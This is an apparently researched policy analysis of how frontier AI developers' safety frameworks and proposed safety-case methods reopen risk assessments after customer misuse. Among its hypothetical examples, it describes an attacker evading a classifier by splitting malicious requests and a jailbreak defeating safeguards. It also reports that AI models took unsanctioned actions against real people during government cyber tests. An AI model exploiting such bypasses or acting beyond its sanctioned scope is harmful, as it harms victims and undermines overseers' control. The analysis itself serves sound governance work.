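The developer should also describe the misuse that prompted the change: which model the attackers used, what the model did, what people did, and how anyone found out. It should explain how this evidence altered the risk model and say whether it still accepts the same amount of risk. If it announced in advance what evidence would lead it to raise or lower the threshold, readers can check the change against that commitment.

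Publishing some of these details would help attackers. Meta already withholds the full steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security. An outside reviewer could instead examine the evidence and publish a judgement on whether it supports the change.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets similar conditions for adjusting the company's safeguard requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A developer could apply much the same conditions to changing a capability threshold after observing misuse.

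Raising a threshold would take more evidence than lowering one. One well-documented attack can show that less ability than the threshold specifies is enough to cause serious harm. To justify a higher threshold, a developer would have to show that many attackers had used a model with the ability in question and still failed, for reasons likely to last. Attackers rarely report their failures, so this evidence would be much harder to collect.

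## Update rules now in force in company frameworks and law

A misuse case can change a risk assessment only if someone reopens the assessment. A developer can reopen one whenever it likes, but its published rules determine when it must do so, how soon, who decides and what the public learns. Most developers have separate rules for the risk assessments of particular models and for the framework that contains the thresholds. They may revise the assessments several times a year, but they usually review the framework once a year.

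### Anthropic's fixed schedule

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses how dangerous Anthropic's models are, how well its safeguards work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Each report covers every model that was publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication.

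Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. Even serious misuse of a model already on sale does not trigger either requirement.

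Such a case can still affect the next scheduled report, in which Anthropic must discuss how effective its safeguards are and anything else material to the risk. It must also describe any noteworthy change it made to its safeguards after an attack and how that change affects the overall level of risk. But if a case came to light the day after one report's cut-off date, the next report might not appear for about seven months (up to 30 days until the first report is published, then up to six months until the next).

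Anthropic's policy is also limited because it requires every report to address only chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. It sets no separate threshold for cyberattacks by customers, although the extortion case of August 2025 and GTG-1002 were both intrusions. Anthropic can add other dangers to a report. It also publishes separate accounts of the misuse it finds, but the policy does not require it to recalculate any risk when it does so.

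Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive it afterwards. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' AI. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to thresholds, but the board must approve them, in consultation with the trust. By the day a change takes effect, Anthropic has to publish the new text and a record of what changed.

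Anthropic may leave material out of the public version of a Risk Report for legal, commercial, privacy or public safety reasons. It must disclose each omission and tries to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees see the full text. An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the omissions would prevent an outside expert from judging the conclusions.

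GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, welcomes Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. This is a particular weakness for misuse, because the company often holds the only logs of what the attacker asked for and what the model did.

### OpenAI's reviews in response to evidence

Misuse can trigger a safeguard review under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which commits the company to reviewing safeguards that appear not to be working as expected, once it has checked the evidence. A jailbreak that worked for weeks would clearly qualify. The rule is harder to apply when an attacker used the model only for tasks the safeguards were never designed to block, such as sorting stolen files, because the safeguards did work as expected.

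OpenAI also reviews the categories of danger it tracks "periodically or when we learn significant new information". The case of the attacker who sorted files could count as such information if it revealed a new route to severe harm.

The framework doesn't specify a number of days for either review. It provides a fast track for the rare case in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, so that the Safety Advisory Group can handle a report urgently. OpenAI's leadership can act without waiting for the group's advice, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision.

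For each major deployment, OpenAI commits to publishing test results and its reasons for releasing the model, and to describing the safeguards if the model is beyond the High threshold. It makes no similar commitment for reviews that follow misuse of an existing model. OpenAI could therefore investigate a case, decide that its safeguards were adequate, and comply with the framework without telling anyone outside the company.

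OpenAI's framework comes up for review at least once a year. In April 2025 OpenAI also expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rewrite was under way on 18 August 2026, two weeks before OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. That left little time for the update, and OpenAI had given no date that would have been a reason to start earlier.

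OpenAI has since added more safety reviews. Under the process it described in November 2026, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. A misuse case could inform the review of the next model, but these reviews do not reopen the assessment of a model that customers already use.

### Google's option and Meta's commitment

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that the company's risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards "may be updated" as a result of monitoring, including information about post-release incidents in the areas the framework covers. This wording allows Google to respond to a misuse case but does not require it to.

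Google's firmer commitments concern new abilities. It assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, except for some low-risk trials. It reassesses later versions if they have gained abilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. This reassessment rule does not apply if attackers find a better way to use an unchanged model. Google may account for that possibility before release by considering how far a model's abilities could improve afterwards and how likely people are to get around the safeguards.

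Google can also adjust its alert thresholds, which are warning levels set slightly below its capability thresholds. It may do so if progress is so fast that the safety margin is no longer adequate, or if a model has reached the alert threshold but staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. The adjustment could therefore make the warning come earlier or later.

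Google reviews the whole framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Google's compliance with it, has been materially undermined. A serious misuse case might provide such grounds. "The appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but Google does not say who that is. Google aims to inform governments if a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Misuse of a model below that level would not meet this condition.

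Meta has the clearest trigger for an update of the four companies. It publishes a preparedness report for each frontier model release and must update the report "promptly" when circumstances materially alter its earlier risk assessment. Its two examples are a major incident involving the model and a change that gives the model more tools or freedom, such as publishing weights that Meta had kept on its own servers.

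"Promptly" could mean days or months, and Meta has some discretion over which incidents are major. But once it accepts that an incident has materially changed the risk, it must revise a public report. The Director of Alignment and Risk, supervised by the Chief AI Officer, is responsible for these reports. Meta may redact a report, but must explain why as far as it safely can. It reviews the framework at least once a year.

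### How OpenAI applies EU and California law

Some update duties come from law, including the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under both laws, and is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's own policy. Anthropic also covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so it may have a legal duty to respond to misuse even though its Responsible Scaling Policy has no misuse trigger.

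OpenAI's legal framework covers much smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework. It applies to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be well above that damage threshold but far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

For models covered by the AI Act, OpenAI keeps a Model Report that documents its risk assessment and safeguards. It must update the report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. OpenAI's examples include a serious incident, further training that materially changes the model's abilities, and new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk. OpenAI completes a new risk assessment before it updates the report, but does not specify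 a number of days for either step.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the Model Reports of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The exception for unchanged abilities would be a poor fit for misuse, because attackers can become much more dangerous while the model stays the same. An update would then depend on the duty to respond to a serious incident.

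OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. It could use this record to commit in advance to what evidence would make it reconsider. For example, if the recorded reasoning assumed that no customer could automate a whole intrusion, one confirmed case would require OpenAI to reassess. The record would be more useful to outsiders if OpenAI also committed to publishing these conditions.

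OpenAI has a separate incident response plan for the first days after a possible incident is discovered. Reports may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether the event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. A response team then investigates the cause and the extent of the damage, and OpenAI checks whether it has to notify the authorities and by what deadline. Notification is separate from reassessing the model, so a company could report an incident on time and still leave its risk estimate unchanged.

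OpenAI assesses the legal framework itself at least once every 12 months. It considers incidents elsewhere in the industry, among other factors, so an attack carried out with Claude could lead OpenAI to change its rules. The company's lawyers oversee any update. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU Code. OpenAI must publish the changes and its justification within 30 days of the update. This deadline doesn't limit how long OpenAI may take to decide that an update is necessary.

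The main rules compare as follows:

| Rules | What starts a review | How soon | Who decides | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | The calendar, a significantly more capable release, or a riskier internal model | Every 3 to 6 months; within 30 days for a riskier internal model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board for policy changes | Risk Report with redactions; new policy text by its effective date |
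| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Evidence that safeguards are failing, or significant new information | No fixed time; yearly for the framework | Leadership, usually on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse it | Test results and reasons for major deployments |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A serious incident or other event that undermines the basis for accepting the risk | No fixed time after an incident; six-monthly check; yearly for the framework | Lawyers oversee framework updates, with oversight by two boards | Details of risk assessments at launch; framework changes within 30 days |
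| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | New abilities; incidents may also lead to an update | No fixed time after an incident; yearly for the framework, or sooner if its adequacy is in doubt | "The appropriate governance function" | Aims to tell governments about unmitigated, material risks at a critical capability level |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | A material change in risk, such as a major incident | "Promptly"; yearly for the framework | Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | Updated preparedness report with redactions |

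### A misuse case two months after release

Suppose a developer discovers, two months after releasing a model, that a customer has used it to break into 20 companies and demand ransoms. The victims lost $30 million in total, and nobody was hurt. The customer got past the classifier by splitting malicious requests into harmless-looking pieces, and the model carried out most of each intrusion. Any of the AI companies would presumably ban the account and retrain the classifier, but their rules differ in what else they require.

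Anthropic would not have to publish an analysis between Risk Reports, because it had neither released a more capable model nor found a riskier one in internal use. If its last report came out on the day of the release, the next would be due one to four months after the discovery. Anthropic would have to mention the retrained classifier if the change was noteworthy and affected the safeguards described in the previous report. It would have to discuss the break-ins only if it considered them material to its risk analysis, and it might not, since the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic would find it much harder to leave out the same bypass if the customer had wanted help with a biological weapon, because the report has to cover that danger and how well the safeguards work against it.

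Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the bypass would be evidence that a safeguard was not working as expected, so the company would have to verify what happened and review whether its safeguards were still sufficient. The $30 million loss is far too small to count as severe harm under the framework, so the case would matter mainly as evidence about larger attacks. If OpenAI found from the logs that the model could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended companies, it would also have to reconsider whether the model had reached the High threshold.

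Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI would also investigate the cause and check whether it had a legal duty to report the case. For a model covered by EU law, OpenAI would then have to decide whether the case had materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. Having 20 victims would not by itself put the model in a higher cyber tier, because the lowest tier already lists "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" as an example. A model that automated the intrusions might belong in the middle tier, and if OpenAI had placed it in the lowest, it would have a strong reason to update the Model Report. If OpenAI concluded that nothing material had changed, the next regular check might come four months after the discovery, and OpenAI could skip that update too if the model's abilities were the same.

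Meta would have to decide whether 20 break-ins amounted to a major incident that materially altered its risk assessment. If so, it would have to update the public preparedness report promptly, without waiting for a scheduled review. Its threat scenarios already include ransom attacks that AI makes much cheaper or faster, provided they cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, so the question would probably be whether $30 million was significant enough. If Meta concluded that the model could substantially contribute to such a scenario, the model would meet the High threshold, and Meta would need safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate or lower. It could add them to a model on its own servers. If it had published the weights, it could still update the report, but it couldn't add safeguards to copies people had already downloaded.

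## Proposed procedures for updating a risk assessment after misuse

Meta has to update a report only after someone at the company decides that an incident was major. Several research groups have proposed procedures that rely less on such judgements. The procedures involve writing down what a risk assessment depends on, measuring those things while customers use the model, and deciding in advance which results should lead to a reassessment.

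### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

The most detailed proposal covers a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep this risk below a chosen limit. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

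Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need. Red-teamers try to get answers from the protected model, and the developer records how much time each spends evading the safeguards as the number of answers grows. Real account bans would interrupt this test, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned one. Another team sets the size of the penalty by timing how long it takes to get new accounts past the identity checks.

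The developer then uses an uplift model to convert evasion time into risk:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage per success. The chance that someone who spends time t succeeds is p(t), and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards lower the risk by delaying people:

chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

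A novice who uses Q answers a day would need r/Q days to work through r answers from an unguarded model. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, and some people give up before they finish. The uplift is the expected harm with the guarded model minus the expected harm with no model.

Suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack that requires 60 answers, and each can use two answers a day. Those who get all 60 have a 10% chance of success, and the rest fail. Without any model, the same people would manage 0.1 successes a year. The developer's limit is one added success a year. (All these numbers are invented.)

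| | No safeguards | Safeguards, as measured by red-teamers | Safeguards, after a shared jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days spent on evasion | 0 | 90 | 6 |
| Total days needed | 30 | 120 | 36 |
| Novices willing to spend that long | 50% | 4% | 45% |
| Successes per year | 5 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Successes added by the model | 4.9 | 0.3 | 4.4 |

The developer could release this model based on the red team's figures, but a jailbreak that spread later would push the risk well over the limit. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the developer keep testing after release. Red-teamers get months to look for weaknesses, and they can search social media or buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice might. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the result as a continuous signal of risk, which a jailbreak bounty could also provide. If the risk estimate is on course to exceed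 the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary, but they show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out their attacks.

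This signal mainly tracks how hard the safeguards are to evade. Experts estimate the number of attempts and the damage per success, and the design has no specific rule for revising those figures after a real case. If twice as many criminals started trying, the risk estimate would stay the same until someone changed the number of attempts by hand. A developer could instead use Bayes' rule to update that number from detected cases.

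No developer is publicly known to have run the whole procedure, but parts of it have been used elsewhere. For instance, the rule that red-teamers may resubmit answers without penalty comes from one of Anthropic's bug bounties. The uplift model also has an interactive version with example settings.

### Claims tied to indicators

A safety case must be updated as models, tools and attackers change. In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as a semi-automated system that links each claim to live measurements. The paper contrasts AI with aircraft software, which stays the same after certification, so the evidence for its safety stays valid longer.

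The term "safety performance indicator" comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes an indicator as a measurement and a limit attached to a particular claim. A reading outside the limit marks the claim for review. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as confirmed break-ins. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example when more prompts than usual almost get past a classifier.

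*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a similar system outside frontier AI. It extends a tool for writing safety cases so that indicators link to claims, assumptions and evidence. Its example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. Straying from the centre line can lead to running off the side of the runway, so engineers can monitor the smaller, more frequent error.

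For frontier AI, Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for a cyber safety case. There is no known trial on a model in public use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) estimates how much confidence a hypothetical cyber-misuse case deserves, but leaves updating that estimate based on indicators to future work.

### A jailbreak that defeats one claim

The novice attack above can show how a single observation spreads through a safety case. This claim tree is a simplified version of the one by Clymer and colleagues, and each claim depends on all the claims indented beneath it:

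- The model adds less than one successful attack a year.
  - It could exceed that limit only by helping novices along one known route.
  - While the safeguards and procedures are in place, its help along that route stays within the limit.
    - The developer corrects the deployment within a month of seeing the risk approach the limit.
    - The developer's evaluations do not underestimate the risk over the coming month.
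      - The red-team tests do not overstate how long evasion takes.
      - The developer does not overstate the time that bans cost an attacker.
      - The uplift model does not understate the risk that follows from those times.
      - The simulations cover the risk if the safeguards suddenly stop working.
    - The current estimate for the coming month is below the limit.
  - The safeguards stay in place or improve.

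Suppose the developer attaches an indicator to the claim about red-team tests. The indicator measures how long novices must spend evading safeguards to get each harmful answer. Red-teamers needed 1.5 days per answer (90 days for 60 answers), and the developer sets the minimum at one day. Monitoring staff then discover that novices using a shared jailbreak need only a tenth of a day. This is below the minimum, so the software marks the claim for review.

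Engineers reproduce the jailbreak and find that it works on the whole set of harmful requests. The jailbreak is now a defeater, the term *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) uses for something that challenges whether a safety argument is sound or complete. The red-team tests did overstate how long evasion takes, because getting 60 answers takes 6 days, not 90.

The claim that the evaluations do not underestimate the risk then fails too. So does the claim that help along the known route stays within the limit and, as a result, the top-level claim. The developer also has to recalculate its current estimate, which used the 90-day figure. Reviewers don't have to start over, because the claims about bans, the known route and the one-month correction still hold unless the jailbreak affects them too.

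A claim that loses its support may still be true. A novice who starts on the day the jailbreak appears needs 36 days to finish, so the model won't immediately add 4.4 successes a year. But someone who already has 50 of the 60 answers could finish in six days, which is why Clymer and colleagues simulate people at different stages of an attempt. If the simulation correctly predicts that the limit is some months away, the developer can use its month to make repairs; otherwise, it should restrict access at once.

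To restore the argument after blocking the jailbreak, the developer would need new red-team tests to find out how long it takes to evade the patched safeguards.

Some real cases would challenge a different claim, that only one known route could push the risk over the limit. A developer's safety case might assume that this route is novices seeking attack code, but the August 2025 extortionist used Claude to set ransom amounts, and GTG-1002 was probably a state group. In the tree by Clymer and colleagues, the claim rests on experts' reading of capability tests. No indicator would mark it for review, so someone would have to notice that a misuse case contradicted it.

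### Triggers fixed in advance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) advises developers to set limits for events outside the company, such as increased use of language models for cybercrime, as well as for their models' abilities. Crossing a limit triggers safeguards, each with a measurable target derived from a risk model. A developer that adopted this proposal would have to reconsider its safeguards after a rise in such crime, even if its model had not changed. It would also have to correct the crime figures for changes in detection.

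Existing frameworks are usually vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* praises Google for including post-release updates in its framework but asks for more detail on what would make one necessary.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers wording, based mainly on the EU Code of Practice, that a developer could copy. It counts both serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, as possible reasons to update a model's report. A failed attack on a power company could therefore reopen an assessment. After a serious incident, the developer would analyse the root cause, including the attacker's inputs and any safeguards that failed. OpenAI's legal framework has related duties because it follows the same Code. No developer is known to have published an account of a misuse case that went through all these steps and changed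 a risk estimate.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that developers write safety cases at set milestones and update their policies based on those cases. Outsiders could then check whether developers kept to the timetable, but misuse discovered between milestones might not be addressed until the next one. There is no known trial of this proposal.

AISI includes new ways of getting round safeguards among the outside developments that call for new tests after release. In August 2026 it also said that it had changed its evaluation protocols because OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). That incident did not involve misuse by customers.

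### Independent investigations and change logs

Other researchers want outsiders to investigate serious AI incidents, as happens in aviation. The US National Transportation Safety Board can visit a crash site, read the flight and maintenance records and interview staff. It has no regulatory powers, so the Federal Aviation Administration issues any new safety rules.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a government agency that could obtain all the information it needs to find an incident's root cause and could require AI providers to make the security and safety changes it recommended. US aviation keeps the power to investigate incidents separate from the power to require changes. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues for separating operators, regulators and investigators, because operators may otherwise suppress reports and regulators may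 politicise them. It also draws on work by Chatzipanagiotis, who wants to separate incident reporting from legal liability so that companies have less reason to withhold reports.

Aviation has long tested this arrangement, but there is no known trial of a comparable investigator for AI misuse. Existing AI incident databases are a weak substitute. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that they lack investigators like aviation's and rely on media reports for details. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that participation is voluntary and that the databases don't work well together.

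A public log could record what followed from each incident. In its example framework, METR calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. METR also keeps a changelog for the example itself. In the August 2025 entry, METR discloses that the new version no longer requires developers to define in advance how much risk they will accept. Readers can therefore see that the example became less strict and that METR was following the final EU Code.

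Companies' announcements can omit changes to their safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' frameworks to find undisclosed changes. When Anthropic moved to a Risk Report every three to six months, its announcement gave the new schedule but did not mention that it had dropped an older requirement for an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power.

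Even a complete changelog would leave out misuse cases that led to no changes. Readers could not tell whether the company had considered such a case and found its risk estimate still sound, or had never considered it. A log organised by incident would solve this if each entry listed the claims staff had reviewed and their reasons for keeping or changing them. No developer is known to publish such a log.

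### Weak indicators, false alarms and self-assessment

Developers can easily count bans and blocked prompts and measure how long they take to patch a jailbreak. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers of less advanced models, suggests publishing targets for jailbreak response time. But a developer could halve its response time and still fail to stop its model from giving an attacker the one answer they needed.

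Clymer and colleagues convert evasion time into expected harm, so a jailbreak that yields only useless answers should barely affect the estimate. This conversion is the least certain part of their design. They describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and do not settle how to handle attacks that need only a few requests or a few days.

Frequent alarms are a separate problem. Suppose a safety case has 50 indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day. Staff would see about 180 false alarms a year, and if only two real problems arose that year, roughly 1% of alarms would point to a real problem. Raising the alarm thresholds would reduce false alarms but might also cause staff to miss a real problem.

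Three proposals partly address how to update a risk assessment after misuse. Clymer and colleagues require a correction only when the total estimated risk approaches the limit, so most individual jailbreaks would lead to a routine patch. METR's example framework starts with automated screening and moves to more intensive tests if the screening, monitoring or incident reports raise concerns. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes a method for deciding which possible defeaters (reasons to doubt a safety case) to address first.

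Caution can also cause false alarms. If a developer doubles each of four factors to be safe, the estimate is 16 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that such evaluations may end up "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason. They leave developing reliable but less cautious tests to future work.

The hardest problem is that developers usually decide for themselves whether their triggers have been met. Clymer and colleagues try to reduce bias in the measurements by having the developer pay red-teamers for successful evasions and give them no shares in the company, since shareholders gain when a model is released. But many of the other claims rest on expert judgement, and the developer runs the whole process. METR's template for less advanced developers goes further by including a yearly outside audit of whether the company has followed its policy.

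Fixing the limit in advance doesn't remove this discretion. In the claim-tree example, a developer that wanted to avoid a review could classify the people using the shared jailbreak as experts rather than novices, so that their times no longer counted towards the indicator. An outside investigator could challenge that classification only with access to the accounts and logs behind it.

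## Whether Anthropic's policy revisions cited observed misuse

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. It did not cite any misuse case as a reason for a change, whether in the changelog to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its online update log or its post on the largest revision. Over the same period, it reported the extortion case of August 2025 and GTG-1002, both of which involved serious misuse of its own models. Outsiders can read the reasons a developer gives for changing its policy, but they rarely see the accounts and logs behind its decisions.

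### Stated reasons, version by version

The count below treats each change that Anthropic lists separately in its changelog as one item and ignores typographical and terminology edits. For version 3.0 the changelog only points to a post, so the items are the three new elements that Anthropic describes there. Each item goes under the main reason Anthropic gave:

- Testing, if Anthropic had found that a test or a testing rule did not work well.
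- Threat model, if it had reconsidered which attackers, abilities or routes to harm matter.
- Governance and wording, if the aim was to change who decides, reports or reviews, or to make the policy clearer or more flexible. Changes of this kind that came without a reason also go here.
- Competition, if the reason was what other AI companies might do.
- Observed misuse, if Anthropic named a case of misuse, or a pattern in its customers' misuse.

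| Version | Testing | Threat model | Governance and wording | Competition | Observed misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
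| 3.4 (July 2026) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 21 | 1 | 0 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. Anthropic called this a clarification, which puts it under governance and wording, but the change may also reflect a new view of the threat. The totals are also a poor guide to importance, because the only item under competition was the central change of the February 2026 rewrite.

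The zero is more reliable, because moving items between the other columns would not change it. But it depends on Anthropic's own lists of changes, which can be incomplete, and it would miss a misuse case that the company discussed only in a Risk Report.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists what informed Anthropic's choice of which dangerous abilities to prioritise: commissioned research, domain experts, forecasters, public research, conversations with other companies and internal discussions. The list does not include misuse found by Anthropic's own staff, although the internal discussions may well have covered it.

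### Experience with testing, and the replication threshold

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, the experience it described was mostly of running its own tests. In the announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company cited lessons from implementing the first version and from risk management in other high-consequence industries. Its review of the first year listed four shortfalls, all in its evaluations. For example, one round had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

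The same revision weakened the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation (roughly, a model's ability to earn its own money and keep copies of itself running). Under version 1.0, a model with this capability would have required ASL-3, Anthropic's stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. Version 2.0 turned the threshold into a checkpoint. When a model reaches it, Anthropic has to run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but the safeguards don't become mandatory.

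Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level called for ASL-3. It did not argue that models had been in use for a year without trying to replicate, or cite any other observation. Anthropic recalibrated the threshold through reanalysis, but the changelog gives only the conclusion, so outsiders have little to check.

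### The exclusion of insiders

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the part of ASL-3 that protects model weights from theft. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered theft by ordinary employees without such access.

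Anthropic's reason was that its biological and chemical threat model involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights hardly changed the risk. For automated AI research, it was worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which does not require theft.

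The first part of this argument compares two probabilities, so observations could have tested it. Anthropic could have compared the number of universal jailbreaks that outsiders had found with the number of attempts by insiders to reach the weights, but the changelog includes no such comparison. It would have been useful because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard in the same month that it first applied the standard to its models and had to meet it.

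### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 came out three months after Anthropic reported GTG-1002. In its post on the rewrite, Anthropic gave three main reasons: its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels were very hard for one company to achieve alone.

The ambiguity came from testing. Anthropic's models could pass most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

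On competition, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and the others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. GovAI reports another argument for the change, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since this would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

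The post comes closest to mentioning misuse in a general remark that new risks had emerged as models became able to browse the web, run code and act over many steps. The remark does not meet the coding rule because it refers to no case and explains no particular change.

Testing was more directly connected to one of the removed thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Koessler and colleagues warned about companies removing thresholds that their models are approaching. Anthropic did keep its existing safeguards and promise regular Risk Reports. But GovAI points out that Anthropic no longer promises that,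 once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, it will explain how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

### The missing cyber threshold

The threshold table in version 3.4 has no row for cyberattacks by customers, and no earlier version is known to have had a formal threshold for them.

Anthropic once planned to consider a capability threshold for cyber operations. In October 2024 it put them on a list of abilities that "require significant investigation", as the critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted. Version 2.2 covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", including by orchestrating extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic planned to consult experts, test its models and consider giving different users different levels of access. It would then set the threshold and safeguards in a future version,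 unless the evidence showed that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities.

GTG-1002 partly fits that description, although the group was spying and the wording concerns destructive attacks. The next major version, 3.0, removed the entry instead of reporting what the investigation had found. GovAI found no explanation for the removal in the new policy and suggested that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

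The definitions in the policy support that guess. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with other harms through its usage policy and other work. By that standard, breaking into a handful of organisations falls far short of a catastrophe, however little human help the model needed.

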